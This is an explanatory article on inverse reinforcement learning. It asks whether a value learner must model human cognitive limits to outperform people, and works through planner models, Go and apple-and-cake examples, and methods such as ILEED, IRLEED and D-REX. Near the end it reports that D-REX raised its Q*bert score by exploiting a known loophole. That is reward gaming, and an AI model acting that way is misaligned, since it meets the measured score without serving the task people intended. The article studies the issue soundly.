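# Must a Machine That Learns Human Values Model Human Cognitive Limits to Do Better Than People?

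## How machines infer goals from behavior, and what it means to do better than people

A value learner is a system that infers what a person wants from their behavior, orders or feedback, and acts on that goal. People make mistakes, so the system needs an account of how their behavior goes wrong. The simplest account is that people do close to the best they could, apart from random slips. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has argued that a learner built on this account can at best imitate people, and that to do better it needs a model of their cognitive limits, meaning how far ahead, how widely and how accurately they can think.

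The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the difficulty with a match of the board game Go. In March 2016, the champion Lee Sedol lost four of five games to AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell pointed out that an observer who assumes Lee is perfectly rational must conclude from his losing moves that he wanted to lose. Russell's own explanation is that Lee wanted to win but could not work out the winning moves.

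A machine that observed only the moves would miss most of the evidence for Russell's explanation. For example, Youkyung Lee (2016) reported in *Human Go champ says machine not superior despite 1:4 defeat* that the champion expressed deep regret at the result and had made his living from Go since he was twelve.

Russell's version simplifies the match. Lee won the fourth game, which a perfectly rational player who wanted to lose would not have done, and he played the fifth for nearly five hours when he could have resigned at the start. An observer who still assumes Lee was perfectly rational therefore needs a stranger explanation, perhaps that his wishes changed from game to game, or that he cared about long, close games and not about the result.

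### Rewards, policies and planners

Researchers usually state the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. They describe the person's situation as a set of states (in Go, board positions), a set of actions (legal moves) and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how much the person wants it. For a player who wants to win, it could be 1 for a won final position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for all earlier positions. A policy specifies which action the person takes in each state, or the probability of each action.

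*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the link between a person's goals and behavior the planner. It treats the planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and shortsightedness. An observer sees behavior, which is evidence about π, but can't infer R from it without some assumption about p. For example, a player who loses may be a skilled planner who wants to lose or a limited planner who wants to win. Russell makes the same point about the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who could logically have wanted to lose the games he won.

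Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behavior, given an assumption about the planner that produced it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and assumed that the behavior was optimal. They found that even under this assumption, many reward functions fit any given policy. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits every policy, because it makes no action better than another. They therefore used a heuristic that prefers the reward function under which the observed policy is most clearly better than the alternatives. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) reserves "IRL" for methods that treat behavior as approximately optimal and uses "inverse planning" when the assumed planner is boundedly rational. In its wider sense, IRL covers both.

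Many methods carry out the inference with Bayes' rule:

P(R | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | R, planner) × P(R)

The learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, computes how likely the observed behavior would be if that candidate were the true one, and updates the probabilities accordingly. That likelihood depends on the planner, so the same behavior can support a different goal if the planner changes.

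### Three assumptions about the planner

The oldest assumption is that the person plans optimally. Write V(s) for the value of being in state s, and Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a there. Then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), with V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) over all actions a.

Here r is the immediate reward, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An optimal person always takes an action with the highest Q. Each state's value depends on the values of the states after it, so the standard solution method is to guess the values, then apply the formula to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing much. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the work in each round as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Each of the 361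 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which allows 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. The rules exclude many of these, but so many remain that no person or program plays Go by this method.

The noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, adds random error:

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions a′. The temperature T sets the amount of noise in the person's choices. Near zero, the person almost always picks the best action, and at very high temperatures the person picks at random. (Many papers write β for 1/T.) The person makes large mistakes less often than small ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines the model using the optimal Q from the previous formula. This version assumes that the person values every option correctly,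 to the end of the game, and errs only in choosing. Skalse and Abate find that most IRL algorithms assume optimality, this model, or a close variant that favors varied behavior.

A limited planner fails earlier, in the valuing. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model one kind of shortsighted person by cutting the calculation off after h rounds:

V₀(s) = 0, and Vₕ(s) = the largest value, over actions a, of r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Vₕ₋₁(s′).

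When h = 1, the person chooses whatever gives the largest immediate reward, and as h grows, their behavior approaches the optimal. Their errors are systematic. They make the same mistake every time they are in the same position, so averaging over many observations does not remove it.

A small calculation shows how much the choice of planner matters. Suppose a beginner at Go can either capture a stone, which gives her a pleasure worth 1 immediately, or make a move that gives her nothing now but secures territory later. An observer initially thinks it equally likely that territory is worth 3 to her or nothing. She captures the stone. With no discounting and T = 1, a noisily rational player would do this with probability e/(e + e³), about 0.12, if she valued territory, and e/(e + 1), about 0.73, if she did not. An observer who assumes she is noisily rational would therefore conclude, by Bayes'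 rule, that territory is worth nothing to her with probability about 0.86.

| Assumed planner | Chance that she wants territory, after one capture | After five captures in similar positions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 0 |
| Noisily rational | 14% | about 0.01% |
| Looks one step ahead | 50% | 50% |

If the beginner wants territory but cannot see it coming, more data makes the observer who assumes noisy rationality more confident in a false conclusion. The observer who assumes one-step planning avoids this error but learns nothing from these positions about whether the beginner wants territory. That observer has to wait for a position in which territory is a single move away.

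Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, made a comparison of this kind using procrastination. Their simulated Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumed optimal choice plus noise assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished it after all, the model's estimate returned almost to its starting point, because the model now attributed all her behavior to heavy noise. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give disproportionate weight to immediate costs and rewards, never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

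A limits model is an explicit account of a person's cognitive bounds that the learner uses to interpret behavior. The crudest kind assumes that the person looks h steps ahead. Theories of human choice might supply a better one, though Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe a long trade-off in these theories between generality and accuracy. Expected utility theory, in which people pick the option with the best average outcome, applies to any situation but predicts real people poorly. From the 1970s, psychologists compiled the shortcuts and biases that people show, which described behavior better but gave little guidance about which shortcut a person would use in a new situation. A more recent approach, resource rationality, aims for both generality and accuracy by assuming that people choose as well as they can, given the effort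 thinking takes and how much of it they can do.

### Four reasons for a bad outcome

Limited computation is only one reason a person may fail to get a good result. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may have picked up the wrong pill through a random slip, or she may falsely believe that the drug works. She may also be taking it for its side effects, in which case she has made no mistake and the observer has misjudged what she wants. Another example, of limited computation, would be a patient who has all the right facts about a dozen drugs, doses and interactions but cannot work out which combination suits her.

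A helper should respond differently in each case. Someone who slipped needs at most a reminder, someone with a false belief needs the correct fact, the patient with too many combinations to consider needs someone to work through them, and the woman who wants the side effects needs to be left alone.

False beliefs and limited computation differ in what would correct the mistake, though they can look similar because a player who misjudges a position also believes something untrue. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's cases, someone walks to a cafe that has already closed. That person may have planned perfectly, and would only need to learn that the cafe was closed to correct the plan. Lee already knew the rules and could see every stone, but he had not worked out what followed from them.

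Temptation fits none of the four neatly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. He knows the facts, needs no long calculation and does not slip at random. A model could predict his next cigarette very well and still miss what he values. In another of their examples, a walker takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe, and the same path could have any of three explanations. She may be avoiding a donut shop she knows she could not resist, she may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed, or she may just like the longer walk.

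A model of Lee Sedol's cognitive limits would probably misinterpret one of his choices in the match against AlphaGo. The program had played less well with the black stones, yet Youkyung Lee reported that the champion chose black for himself in the last game, giving AlphaGo its better color. An observer who had learned to attribute all of his bad choices to short look-ahead would explain this one the same way. More likely, he wanted something besides the win, such as a victory over the program at its strongest.

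### Three senses of exceeding people

"Better than people" can mean at least three things, and they make different demands on a learner.

One way for a machine to do better than people is to beat the demonstrator, the person whose behavior it observes. To do this, it must perform the same task and score higher by that person's own goal. Regret measures the value a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward function, so the machine beats the demonstrator if its regret is lower. This may not require much skill, since a system that plays for a beginner only has to play better than the beginner. But nobody can observe the true reward function directly, and a machine with the wrong goal can score higher on that goal while the person ends up worse off.

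Beating the best available person is a separate achievement, and it requires a shared measure of success. In chess, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Rawat and Rust recount how programs used this reward to surpass the best human players by playing against themselves. The programs did not have to infer anybody's goal. This kind of success also doesn't guarantee the other kind. A program that can defeat Lee may still be a poor stand-in for a hobbyist who wants a pleasant evening and an interesting game.

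The last sense, going beyond human experience, means pursuing a person's goal well in situations that no person has handled. Imitation helps little here because there are no demonstrations to copy, but a reward function can still rank the outcomes. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of makes modest use of this transferability. Google Maps learned a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24 percent. This result shows better recommendations for familiar kinds of journey, but it does not establish that the recommended routes serve travelers' goals better than the travelers' own choices do.

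Inferring the right goal also matters most when the machine goes beyond human experience. Skalse and Abate prove that, under each of the standard planner assumptions, the remaining ambiguity about the reward function does no harm while the learner stays in the environment where it learned, but they can't guarantee this once it moves to a new one. Two reward functions that imply the same choice in every situation the demonstrator faced may imply opposite choices in one she never faced, where there is no human performance to compare the result with.

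## Why treating people as near-optimal seems to hold a learner at human level

Christiano set out the argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He thought value learning was promising and expected it to work for narrow tasks such as driving, where people act roughly rationally and a simple account of their errors is roughly right. He doubted it would work for designing a city or running a company.

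His argument starts from the premise that people will eventually want value learners to make better decisions than the best available human experts in many important uses. A learner that only equals its teacher will therefore not be enough.

Researchers usually improve a model of human behavior by bringing its predictions closer to what people do. A perfectly accurate model would be a complete table of what a person would do in every situation, mistakes included. A machine that acts on this table does what the person would have done, so the model leads, in Christiano's words, "exactly to human mimicry and no farther".

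To do better than the person, the machine must keep the behavior in the table that serves the person's goals and drop the behavior that doesn't. It needs a model of the person's mistakes to tell the two apart, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

As with the losing Go player, behavior alone can't show which error model is right. Standard machine learning rewards accurate prediction, so it gives no reason to choose between models that predict equally well. Even a learner with unlimited computing power and the complete table of human behavior would face this difficulty, which Christiano calls the "easy goal inference problem". He also doubts that writing an error model by hand is any easier than writing a complete model of human behavior.

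Predicting a person's choices accurately doesn't by itself prevent a learner from doing better than the person. A learner that found the person's true reward function and true planner would predict every choice perfectly, and it could do better than the person by optimizing that reward function. But many false combinations of reward function and planner predict just as well, so accuracy alone gives the learner no basis for picking the true one.

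The argument also applies to every kind of mistake, so it does not by itself show that a machine must model cognitive limits. But *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that any method of learning rewards from people contains a model of how they produce the data. A learner that treats people as optimal also has an error model, which assumes that they make no errors.

### Shah's version for inverse reinforcement learning

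Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, applied the argument to IRL in Lucas Perry's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). A learner that assumes people are optimal looks for a reward function R for which the person's policy is the best possible, then computes the best policy for R. The person's policy is already the best for R, so the machine will probably do what the person did. Shah's example is a graduate student who plans badly, works frantically as a deadline approaches and misses it anyway. A learner that assumes the student is optimal might infer that graduate students like to miss deadlines.

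The "probably" is necessary because R may have several optimal policies. With the all-zero reward function, for example, a machine could do anything. It might beat the person by luck, but its observations would not have helped.

One early algorithm has the ceiling built into its guarantee. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng (2004) assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might include speed and distance from other cars. The value of a policy is then

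V(π) = w · μ(π)

where μ(π) lists how much of each feature the policy accumulates over time, with later amounts discounted, and w lists the unknown weights. Their algorithm searches for a policy whose feature totals nearly match the expert's. With the weights scaled so that ‖w‖ is at most 1, totals that differ by at most ε give values that differ by at most ε:

|V(learner) − V(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

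The learner never has to learn w. Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that this bound keeps the learner's performance close to the expert's, whether the expert is good or poor.

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano adds that the method copies every quirk of the expert that a linear combination of the features can measure. It can also perform worse than the expert. Suppose a human sometimes collects a star in a video game, and the machine can't learn how. The algorithm may treat collecting stars as what distinguishes human play. A machine that then spends its time trying to collect them can score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score.

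Many researchers want the learner to imitate people, so they don't consider a human-level ceiling a defect. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines IRL as recovering a reward function whose noisily optimal policy imitates the expert.

### An apple, a cake and a corridor

A small example shows why a learner can get stuck at human level and how modeling people's cognitive limits can help it do better. An apple is worth 2 to a person and a cake is worth 10. She can have only one, she doesn't mind walking, and she looks one step ahead. In situation 1, the apple is next to her and the cake is beyond a corridor. She compares the apple with an empty stretch of corridor and takes the apple. In situation 2, both are next to her, and she takes the cake. An observer sees situation 1 nine times and situation 2 once.

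Suppose the learner assumes that she plans perfectly. If only the apple and the cake carry reward, her choices in situation 1 imply that the apple is worth at least as much as the cake, and her choice in situation 2 implies the reverse. Both can be true only if the two are worth exactly the same, which gives the learner no reason to prefer either. To explain why she switches so consistently, the learner needs a richer reward function, such as one that includes a dislike of the corridor. If the apple is worth 2, the cake 10 and the corridor −9, then in situation 1 the cake is worth only 1 after the walk, so taking the apple is optimal. The learner then takes the apple in situation 1 and the cake in situation 2, as she does. It has the correct values for both foods but does no better than she does, because it has interpreted her mistake as a dislike of the corridor.

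A noisily rational learner at temperature 1 can keep the simpler reward function, since it can attribute some of her choices to slips. Write Δ for how much more the apple is worth than the cake. The model gives her the same chance of taking the apple in both situations:

P(apple) = exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + 1)

The observer saw nine apples and one cake, so the best fit makes this probability 0.9, which gives Δ = ln 9, or about 2.2. The learner concludes that she prefers apples and took the cake by mistake. It takes the apple even in situation 2, where she took the cake, so it does worse than the person it learned from.

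The true value is Δ = −8. Under the noisily rational model, that value would require her to have slipped nine times in a row, which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻³². Shah described the same problem in an interview with Filan (2020). To treat a systematic mistake as noise, the learner would have to assume that a coin came up tails every time the person was in that situation, so it infers instead that the person wanted the result.

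The noisy learner's conclusion also depends on how often each situation came up. If the observer had seen situation 1 once and situation 2 nine times, the same calculation would give Δ = −2.2. The learner would then take the cake in both situations and do better than she does, even though her goals and planning had not changed.

A learner that knows she looks only one step ahead interprets situation 1 differently. She would have taken the apple there whatever the cake was worth, so her nine choices show only that she would rather have an apple than nothing. In situation 2 she could compare the two foods and took the cake, so the learner concludes that she values the cake more. The learner can plan more than one step ahead, so it goes down the corridor in situation 1 and earns 10 in both situations.

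| | What the learner infers | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person herself | | 2 | 10 |
| Learner that assumes optimality | She dislikes the corridor | 2 | 10 |
| Noisily rational learner, T = 1 | She prefers apples | 2 | 2 |
| Learner that knows the one-step limit | She prefers cake | 10 | 10 |

Modeling human limits helps here only by removing false evidence. Choices made when the larger prize is out of sight are not evidence of its value, as with the beginner at Go. Without situation 2, the learner would therefore have no good reason to fetch the cake.

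Her easy choice, where one step of planning was enough, shows her goal. Suppose she also slips at random, with T = 1, and the learner starts out thinking the cake is equally likely to be worth 10 to her or nothing. Seeing her choose it once over an apple worth 2 raises the probability that it is worth 10 from 50 percent to about 89 percent. Shah suggested to Perry that learners could use this more generally, by assuming that people act nearly optimally when the consequences are obvious to them and are less likely to find the best action as a task requires more computation.

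An easy choice may reveal only which option a person likes best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents that are still learning to act well and whose average regret shrinks toward zero. In general, an observer can infer which action such an agent prefers in each state, but not how it ranks the alternatives. In the example, knowing that she prefers the cake is enough, because walking takes no effort. If the effort of walking lowered her reward by 5, the learner would need to know that she values the cake at least 5 more than the apple, and seeing her take it once would not show that.

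The learner that infers a dislike of the corridor and the learner that assumes one-step planning both account for all ten choices perfectly, and differ only in what they would recommend next. Christiano described this difficulty, and more observations of the same two situations would not resolve it. If she does hate the corridor, the learner that assumes one-step planning will send her down it for a cake she would rather have gone without.

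Allowing for some error without specifying where it occurs doesn't solve the problem either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes each demonstrator by an upper limit on how much value their behavior loses, with no model of how the errors arise. In the example, the limit must allow her to lose 8 in situation 1, or the learner would rule out her true reward function. But if she may also lose 8 in situation 2, the apple could be worth up to 8 more than the cake, so this learner can't tell from her behavior alone which food she prefers. The paper's method uses several demonstrators, each with a separate limit, because their combined behavior can provide information that one person's does not.

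### When the conclusion holds

A learner that assumes its teacher is optimal performs exactly as well as the teacher if it acts in the same situations with the same options, and if the reward functions it considers include one that makes the teacher's errors optimal. The teacher's policy must also be the only optimal one for the reward function the learner picks, and the learner must be able to carry it out. The learner then follows the teacher's policy, which has the same value in a given environment no matter who follows it.

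Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved a version of this for IRL with noisily optimal behavior. They let the learner choose any reward function over states and actions, with no penalty for complicated ones. Reinforcement learning with that reward then produces a policy that visits each state and takes each action there exactly as often as the expert does, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of rewards over those visits, so the learner earns exactly as much true reward as the expert, even if it never finds the true reward function. The theorem requires complete knowledge of the expert's policy. Ho and Ermon warn that with a finite set of demonstrations, exact matching would keep the learner out of every situation missing from the data.

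A rich enough class can absorb any error at all. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the full set of reward functions for which a policy π is exactly what a noisily rational agent with temperature λ would do:

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + f(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) f(s′)

Here f can be any function of the state. Setting it to zero leaves λ log π(a|s), which rewards each action according to how often the person takes it. With λ = 1, an action she takes nine times in ten gets a reward of about −0.1, and one she takes once in ten gets about −2.3. This reward function fits both her mistakes and her good choices because it encodes only how she behaves. A noisily rational learner that could assign separate rewards in the two apple-and-cake situations would fit her this way. It would go back to taking the cake in situation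 2, which would raise its performance to her level but not above it.

In new situations, the learner can do better or worse than the person it learned from. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that IRL carries over to such situations better than copying actions does. Suppose the cake is now three steps away across a lawn, the apple is next to the person, and she takes the apple. A learner that wrongly inferred she dislikes corridors assigns no penalty to lawns, so it takes the cake and earns 10 to her 2, without any model of her limits. But any corridor penalty above 8 fits her original choices, so the learner could instead have inferred a penalty of 12. It would then refuse a cake at the end of a corridor even when there was nothing else to eat.

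New options have a similar effect. If the machine could pass the cake through a hatch in the wall, the supposed dislike of the corridor would no longer matter. The demonstrator may gain options too. In the essay on Arbital, Christiano disputes the common view that mimicry can't scale beyond human level. He argues that the people giving the demonstrations can use AI systems themselves. A machine that imitates them could then far exceed unaided people.

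The class of reward functions may also be too narrow to explain the person's errors. In that case, as Ho and Ermon note, the learner may fail to imitate the expert. This happened to the noisily rational learner with the apple and the cake, which had no way to represent the corridor and did worse as a result. Syed and Schapire found a way to make a restriction useful. They assume that the learner knows in advance which features are good and which are bad, though not how much each one matters. It then looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the expert:

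v* = max over policies ψ, min over weights w, of w · (μ(ψ) − μ(expert))

Bad features count with their signs reversed, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Syed and Schapire prove that v* is at least zero, and that it is positive whenever some policy obtains more of every good feature than the expert does. The learner can then beat the expert whatever the true weights are. This works well when the expert is simply wasteful, but it would gain nothing in the example of the apple and the cake, because every extra cake means one apple fewer.

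*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations in which assuming optimality did less damage than the argument might suggest. The demonstrators moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some looked only a short way ahead, and others were overconfident or gave in to nearby temptations. When the demonstrators made no random errors, a learner that assumed they were optimal earned 83 to 88 percent of the maximum reward. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals its location, so the machine only has to go there and stay. They compared the learner's reward with the maximum, not with the demonstrator's, so these figures do not show that the learner did better than the demonstrator.

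Random noise is the only kind of error that a noisily rational learner can correct without further help. Suppose that, instead of being short-sighted, the person sees the whole route but absent-mindedly takes the apple one time in ten, in both situations. That person earns 9.2 on average. The learner sees nine cakes for every apple and infers that the cake is worth 2.2 more. The true difference is 8, but the learner still ranks the cake above the apple, so it always takes the cake and earns 10.

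For one-off choices like these, the learner does better than a person who sometimes slips if the person still picks the best option more often than any other in every situation, and the learner always takes the option it has inferred to be best. If it instead matched how often the person picks each option, as Ho and Ermon's does, it would reproduce the slips and also earn 9.2. When situations share a reward function, the person may not need to favor the best option in every situation, because good choices in some can outweigh systematic errors in others. That is how the noisy learner came out ahead when situation 2 was the common one.

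Shah and colleagues found that modeling noise helped greatly when the demonstrator's only errors were random. A learner that assumed noisy rationality earned 91 percent of the maximum, compared with 9 percent for one that assumed optimality. When the demonstrator was short-sighted but made no random errors, the learner that assumed noisy rationality did slightly worse, earning 77 percent compared with 83 percent for the one that assumed optimality.

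These gains are consistent with Christiano's argument, since random noise is an error model, though a very simple one. They count against the stronger claim that only a model of cognitive limits will work. Filan suggested to Shah that the many strange ways people go wrong are a reason to use the noisily rational model, because it assumes so little about them. Shah mostly agreed, saying that a usable model has to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and that the noisily rational model does both. But he expected it to need more data than a model with the right biases, and probably to learn the wrong reward function when people's mistakes are systematic.

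## Ways to outperform a teacher without modeling human limits

Researchers have found several ways, beyond the noisily rational model, for a machine to outperform the people it learned from. None explicitly models cognitive limits, but each relies on some other assumption, either about how people go wrong or about what they want.

A good test for these methods is a mistake that everyone makes. Cognitive limits produce many such mistakes, since a plan too long for one person to work out is probably too long for most people. In the apple and cake example, every person the learner observes would ignore the cake at the end of the corridor. A method that works only when people make different mistakes does not solve the hardest part of Christiano's problem.

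### Averaging over many people

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied how a program trained only to imitate chess players could play better than all of them. They trained three small language models on games from the website Lichess, with players' ratings capped at 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third (a higher rating means a stronger player). The models received each game as a line of text, without the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board, and learned to predict how the text continued.

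Prediction alone can't beat the best teacher. Suppose k players contribute equally to the data, and player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). The best possible predictor matches their average:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

A program that picks moves with these probabilities earns the average of the players' rewards, which can't be higher than the best player's. Zhang and colleagues therefore lowered the program's sampling temperature, which works like T in the noisily rational model. When the temperature is near zero, the program always plays the move with the highest predicted probability, which amounts to a vote among the players. They prove that in this setting the program can't beat the best player without a low temperature.

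To see why voting helps, suppose a position has ten legal moves. Each player finds the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random among the other nine, so each wrong move gets less than 7 percent of the choices. A program that copies the players' frequencies also finds the best move 40 percent of the time, while one that always plays the most common move finds it every time.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, based on 300 games each against the chess engine Stockfish. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the weakest model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder,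 and that a vote removes these blunders if different players make different ones.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 with added noise, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. They also found that moves in common positions varied less in the data that included stronger players. This would make sense if the stronger players mostly shared their remaining mistakes, though the experiment did not test this directly.

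Voting makes a shared mistake more frequent. If 60 percent of players make the same mistake, a program that copies their frequencies makes it 60 percent of the time, while a program that follows the majority makes it every time. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts cannot.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect skill denoising and describes two other ways a model can outperform its sources, skill selection and skill generalization. The paper tests all three with invented facts about fictional people and places. In the denoising test, each simulated expert knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts, who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. The experts gave such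 varied wrong answers that the right answer was usually still the most common one.

Abreu and colleagues note that people who are not experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote can fail. Selection can still work if people write more about what they know, as when lawyers comment on law more than others do. For two experts a and b, a model that reproduces their combined writing can beat both only if

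E[(r(a,x) − r(b,x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here r(a,x) is how well expert a answers question x, and g(a|x) is the probability that a text about x came from expert a. In other words, experts who know more about a topic must tend to write more of the text about it. In the simulations, a model trained on enough experts became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, provided the experts wrote mostly about the facts they knew. Selection can correct a mistake that most people make, but only if someone gets the answer right.

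Generalization can produce an answer that no expert had. For example, one expert might know which country a person was born in, and another might know that country's capital. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model on single facts, plus 80,000 combinations of two facts where one expert knew both. They then tested it on combinations where no expert knew both. It answered 34 percent correctly, versus 20 percent for a simple guessing strategy, and more than 60 percent when it first wrote out the intermediate fact.

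This is the most promising of their results for the problem of shared limits, because the model filled a gap that every expert had. But the experts in this test wrote nothing false, and a model that can combine two true statements may still be unable to correct a false statement that everyone believes.

### Estimating each teacher's skill

A simple vote counts a beginner and a grandmaster equally. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, developed a method called ILEED that estimates each teacher's skill from the demonstrations themselves. It needs to know which teacher gave which demonstration, but not which teachers are good. It assumes that teacher i chooses action a in state s with probability

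πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|

where π* is the best policy, |A| is the number of available actions and ρᵢ(s) is the teacher's skill in that state, between 0 and 1. A teacher with a skill of 0.8 follows the best policy 80 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random. The method searches for the policy and the skill levels that together make the observed behavior most likely. Because skill can vary by state, the learner can copy one teacher's dishwashing and another's vacuuming.

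In one simulation, an agent had to unlock a door, get past a strip of lava and reach a target square. Each of three teachers was expert at one of these tasks and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70 out of 1, and the best teacher scored 0.44. ILEED lost this advantage when the teachers followed the expert policy half the time outside their specialties. It then scored 0.86, and the best teacher scored 0.90.

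ILEED can also detect differences in skill among real people. Beliaev and colleagues divided human chess players into five groups by rating and applied the method to their endgames without giving it the ratings. Its skill estimates rose with each higher-rated group, though only from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest.

ILEED can't recognize a mistake that nearly everyone makes, because it measures teachers' skill only by how well their behavior fits a policy inferred from the same teachers. Suppose ten people each choose once between two actions, and nine make the same mistake while one chooses correctly. If the common choice were the best one, nine perfectly skilled people and one who picked at random would produce these choices with probability 1/2. If the rare choice were best, the nine others would have to be picking at random, and the probability would be (1/2)⁹, or about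 1 in 500. The method therefore favors the mistaken choice by a factor of 256 and rates the one person who chose correctly as unskilled.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extended the idea to systematic errors. Their method, IRLEED, gives each teacher a noise level and also a personal distortion of the reward function. If f(s,a) lists the features of an action and θ lists their true weights, teacher i acts as though the reward were

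rᵢ(s,a) = (θ + εᵢ) · f(s,a)

where εᵢ is that teacher's bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that standard IRL, applied to all the demonstrations at once, does only as well as the average teacher. IRLEED did much better in simulations with noisy, biased teachers. It scored up to 1.56 times as much as the best teacher at balancing a pole and up to 1.34 times as much at landing a spacecraft.

IRLEED comes closer to modeling human limits than the other methods here, although its bias terms describe a distorted goal and not a failure to think far enough ahead. IRLEED depends on the teachers having different biases. In these simulations, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each teacher's bias separately, so the true goal was most of what the teachers had in common.

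IRLEED would fail if every teacher had the same bias b, because behavior depends only on the sum θ + εᵢ. The true weights θ with a bias of b fit the data exactly as well as the false weights θ + b with no bias. The practical version of IRLEED also penalizes large biases, to keep it from fitting each teacher's behavior separately, and this penalty favors the false weights. For example, if everyone avoided corridors because they could not see past them, IRLEED would infer that people dislike corridors.

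### Learning from worse behavior

A learner can also try to find out what separates good attempts from bad ones, then go further in the same direction. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) does this with a method called D-REX, which trains a program to imitate the teacher, then makes the program worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. The Atari video game experiments used five noise levels, from 2 percent random actions to 100 percent.

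Brown and colleagues assume that noisier attempts are worse, which gives them a ranking without anyone having to judge the attempts. The learner then looks for a reward function that agrees with the ranking, using the formula

P(attempt j is better than attempt i) = exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j)))

where R(j) is the total reward for attempt j. Finally, the machine uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible.

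Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its teacher. It applies when the learned reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights add up to at most 1, ignoring their signs:

V(best policy) − V(teacher) > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

V is value under the true reward function, and e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. d is the largest gap, over all features, between the learner's total and the best policy's total. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the reward error adds 2 to the right-hand side. If d is zero, the learner is then certain to beat any teacher who falls more than 2 short of the best possible value.

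The condition is easier to meet with a poor teacher, who leaves more room for improvement. But it also requires an accurate reward function, and misinterpreting the teacher's mistakes would make the reward function less accurate.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all but Pong. A simulated running robot scored more than five times as much as its teacher. These figures come from the best of three training runs per task, and the teachers were programs that had been only partly trained, not people. The largest gain was in the game Q*bert, where the score rose from 850 to more than 22,000 because the learner exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

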